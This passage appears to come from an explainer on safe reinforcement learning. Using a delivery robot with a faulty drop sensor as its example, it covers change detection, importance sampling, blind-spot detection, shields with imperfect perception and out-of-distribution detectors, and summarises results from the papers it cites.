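| 1,000 | About 0.2% of alarms | About 14 |

The figures are for a penalty of 30, at which the robot should ignore the old sensor's alarms. With a memory of 50, a single true alarm raises the robot's estimate above the stopping threshold, and most runs of 50 contain at least one by chance. With a memory of 1,000, the robot rarely stops needlessly but is slow to notice changes.

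*Change detection* avoids much of this tradeoff by testing whether recent alarms fit the sensor's old record or a new one. About 1.9% of alarms are true before the repair and 49% after it, so each true alarm multiplies the odds of a repair by 26, and each false one roughly halves them. Suppose the robot initially puts the chance of a repair at 1 in 1,000. After one true alarm, it estimates a 3.1% chance that the next will be true, just below the 3.3% threshold for stopping. After two in a row, its estimate is 21%, so it stops at the next alarm.

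With the old sensor, two alarms in a row are both true only about once in 2,900 pairs, so the robot will seldom stop because of a coincidence. But a detector designed for a repaired sensor that is right half the time will be slower to notice a smaller improvement. It is simpler to tell the robot when a technician has worked on the sensor, so that it starts with a much higher probability of a repair.

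### Practising for rare emergencies

An agent can't learn to respond to a true alarm if it has never encountered one. In 1,000 ordinary approaches, the robot meets one drop on average. A simulator could put a drop on one approach in ten, so the robot would meet about 100 drops in the same number of approaches. Unlike intrinsic fear, which keeps past catastrophes in an agent's training data, a simulator can supply catastrophes before any have happened.

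The added drops would also teach the robot that alarms are far more reliable than they are. In the simulator, 68% of alarms would be true, so the robot would learn to stop even when the penalty is only 30. In 2008 Jordan Frank, Shie Mannor and Doina Precup proposed correcting for this with *importance sampling*, which generates rare events more often than they really occur and reduces their weight in learning. Here, each drop would have a weight of 0.01, and each safe approach a weight slightly above 1. With these weights, the 95 true alarms and 45 false ones in 1,000 simulated approaches would again give a 1.9% chance that an alarm is true, but the robot would have learned from far more drops.

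A simulator helps only with hazards its designers thought to include. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that trained without ambulances. If the car can't distinguish an ambulance from other traffic, it will confidently keep driving when it should pull over, and more training in the same simulator won't help.

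Their method uses feedback from a person, or from a machine with better sensors, to estimate where the agent has *blind spots*. A situation is a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in any of the real situations that look the same to the agent. Good outcomes therefore can't rule out a blind spot, however many there are, but a single bad one proves it. The delivery robot's loading bay is a blind spot if the robot can't tell it from a corridor.

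Because blind spots are rare, Ramakrishnan and colleagues also repeat examples of them in training and then correct the resulting probabilities, which the agent can use to decide when to ask for help. In two simple games, this worked better than the methods they compared it with. Stopping the agent when it was about to make a mistake gave it useful feedback, but demonstrations sometimes missed important mistakes because an expert avoids the places where the agent would make them. The method also assumes that blind spots go along with something the agent can observe, as when an ambulance might be larger than most cars.

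### Limiting falls directly

If a robot ignores its alarm because the penalty for a fall is too low, designers can raise the penalty. They can also set a limit on falls, or make the robot give more weight to bad outcomes than to the average outcome. The last two methods have odd effects on the delivery robot.

Suppose the designers allow at most 10 falls in 100,000 approaches and otherwise reward fast delivery. The robot falls 100 times if it always ignores the alarm and 5 times if it stops whenever the alarm sounds, with those 5 falls happening when the alarm is silent. The most rewarding policy within the limit is to ignore about one alarm in 19 at random, which adds 5 falls and brings the total to the 10 allowed.

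Or suppose the robot judges each choice by the average of the worst 1% of its outcomes. If it keeps driving after an alarm, it falls 1.9% of the time, so the worst 1% of outcomes are all falls, and the robot stops even if the penalty is only 30. In effect, this divides the stopping threshold by 100. But with a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is so low that the robot also stops when the alarm is silent, and it never delivers anything.

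Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent trained with penalties for unsafe actions may still choose one. Their approach blocks such actions.

### Overrides that learning can't weaken

A *shield* is a separate program that prevents an agent from taking unsafe actions, whatever the agent has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build one. Engineers write a safety rule in formal logic and make a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. A program then works backwards from every state that breaks the rule, marking the states from which the agent might be unable to avoid breaking it. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent out of these states. For example, it would make a car heading for a cliff brake while the car still has room to stop.

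The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or wait for the agent to choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. Either way, the agent can still take any safe action. Könighofer and colleagues note that replacing actions can confuse learning unless the agent credits the reward to the action actually taken. Otherwise, a delivery robot that chose to drive on but was made to stop would learn that driving on after an alarm reduces its reward by 1 and never leads to a fall.

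The shield's guarantee depends on how accurate its model is. With a perfect map of every staircase, the shield could keep the robot away from all of them, and the robot would hardly need a drop sensor. A shield that has to rely on the drop sensor stops the robot at all 5,090 alarms, 4,995 of which are false. With a penalty of 1,000, these stops are well worth making, but staff who see more than 50 stops for every real drop will be tempted to switch the shield off.

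Könighofer and colleagues think it is too optimistic to assume that sensors never fail and too pessimistic to assume that they always do. They suggest shields that block an action only if its probability of causing harm is above a set limit. With a limit of 5%, the shield would let the delivery robot ignore its original alarm. The designers would then have built the discounting into the shield, and after the alarm was repaired, the shield would still let the robot ignore it until someone updated the alarm's error rates.

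A better rule might require the delivery robot to either stop or look whenever the alarm sounds. If looking were always accurate, the robot would lose about 750 over 100,000 approaches with a penalty of 30, and about 5,600 with a penalty of 1,000. In both cases, that is much less than it would lose by always stopping at alarms or always ignoring them, so staff would have less reason to disable the rule.

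People may also distrust a shield because they can't see why it intervened. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) observes that a shield's decisions are often as hard to interpret as those of the agent it restricts, because formal methods generate shields automatically. The paper describes decision trees, which lay out a decision as a series of simple questions, as an increasingly common way to represent such systems.

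### Shields with unreliable sensors

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built a shield for a simulated robot that represented an aeroplane following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position from camera images. The shield replaced the single estimate with a set of positions that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It allowed only actions that were safe for every position in the set.

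If no action is safe for all of them, the robot is *stuck*. Demanding more confidence made the sets larger, so the robot left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck robot might take another reading, halt or alert a person, but didn't test these options.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) adds memory and allows for uncertainty about the sensor's error rates. If the drop sensor sounded at 19 of 20 drops in testing, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99.9%. The paper's strictest shield tracks every belief consistent with such ranges and with what the agent has seen so far. It allows only actions that are probably safe under all of those beliefs.

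The table compares this with two simpler shields, each at the setting that gave the fewest failures in 200 runs. In the obstacle task, the agent had only three possible observations from which to work out which of 50 states it was in.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the latest observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
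| Keeps one belief, with fixed error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Keeps every plausible belief | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

In the taxiing task, the strictest shield reduced failures, and the agent finished about as many runs as it did with the single belief (53% against 49%). In the obstacle task, the strictest shield also reduced failures, but the agent finished only 14% of its runs, compared with 32% with the single belief. In a pole-balancing task where observations nearly always revealed the true state, a simple shield was just as good.

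The strictest shield was too slow for the two largest tasks. Its formal guarantee is also weak over long runs because a small risk at each step adds up. On the obstacle task, the shield guaranteed at least a 28% chance of avoiding failure over 25 steps, but in practice the agent avoided failure 94% of the time.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

All these shields need a model of what can go wrong. Another safeguard is a detector that raises an alert when a situation differs from those in the agent's training, so that a simpler and safer policy can take over. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such detectors prevent accidents.

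A simulated robot arm learned to pick up a box and move it, succeeding in 99 of 100 runs. The task was then changed in five ways: a bigger box, a heavier box, a ball instead of a box, a box near the edge of the table, and a sliding box. An accident meant dropping the object on the floor or from more than 10 cm above the table.

The three detectors distinguished altered runs from ordinary ones well, averaging about 0.9 on the usual measure, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. But an alert is useful only if it comes in time, so Haider and colleagues replayed each accident to find the last moment at which freezing the arm would have prevented it, and counted only alerts before then.

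| How the detector works | Score for spotting a change | Hit rate for preventable accidents | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each state with those in training | 0.90 | 52% | 85% |
| Predicts several steps ahead from recent states | 0.89 | 55% | 84% |
| Predicts the next state from the current state and action | 0.90 | 65% | 81% |

Averaged over the five altered tasks, each of the three detectors was less likely to give a timely alert before a preventable accident than to give a false alarm when there was no such accident. An agent that learned from the outcomes would soon, and rightly, discount these alerts as a sign of danger.

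The detectors responded to what was unfamiliar, which was often harmless. The arm still moved the heavy box successfully in 82 of 100 runs. The heavy box also looked normal until the arm tried to lift it, so even the best detector gave a timely alert before only 43% of accidents with that box. With the sliding box, freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of 68 accidents, however early the alert came.
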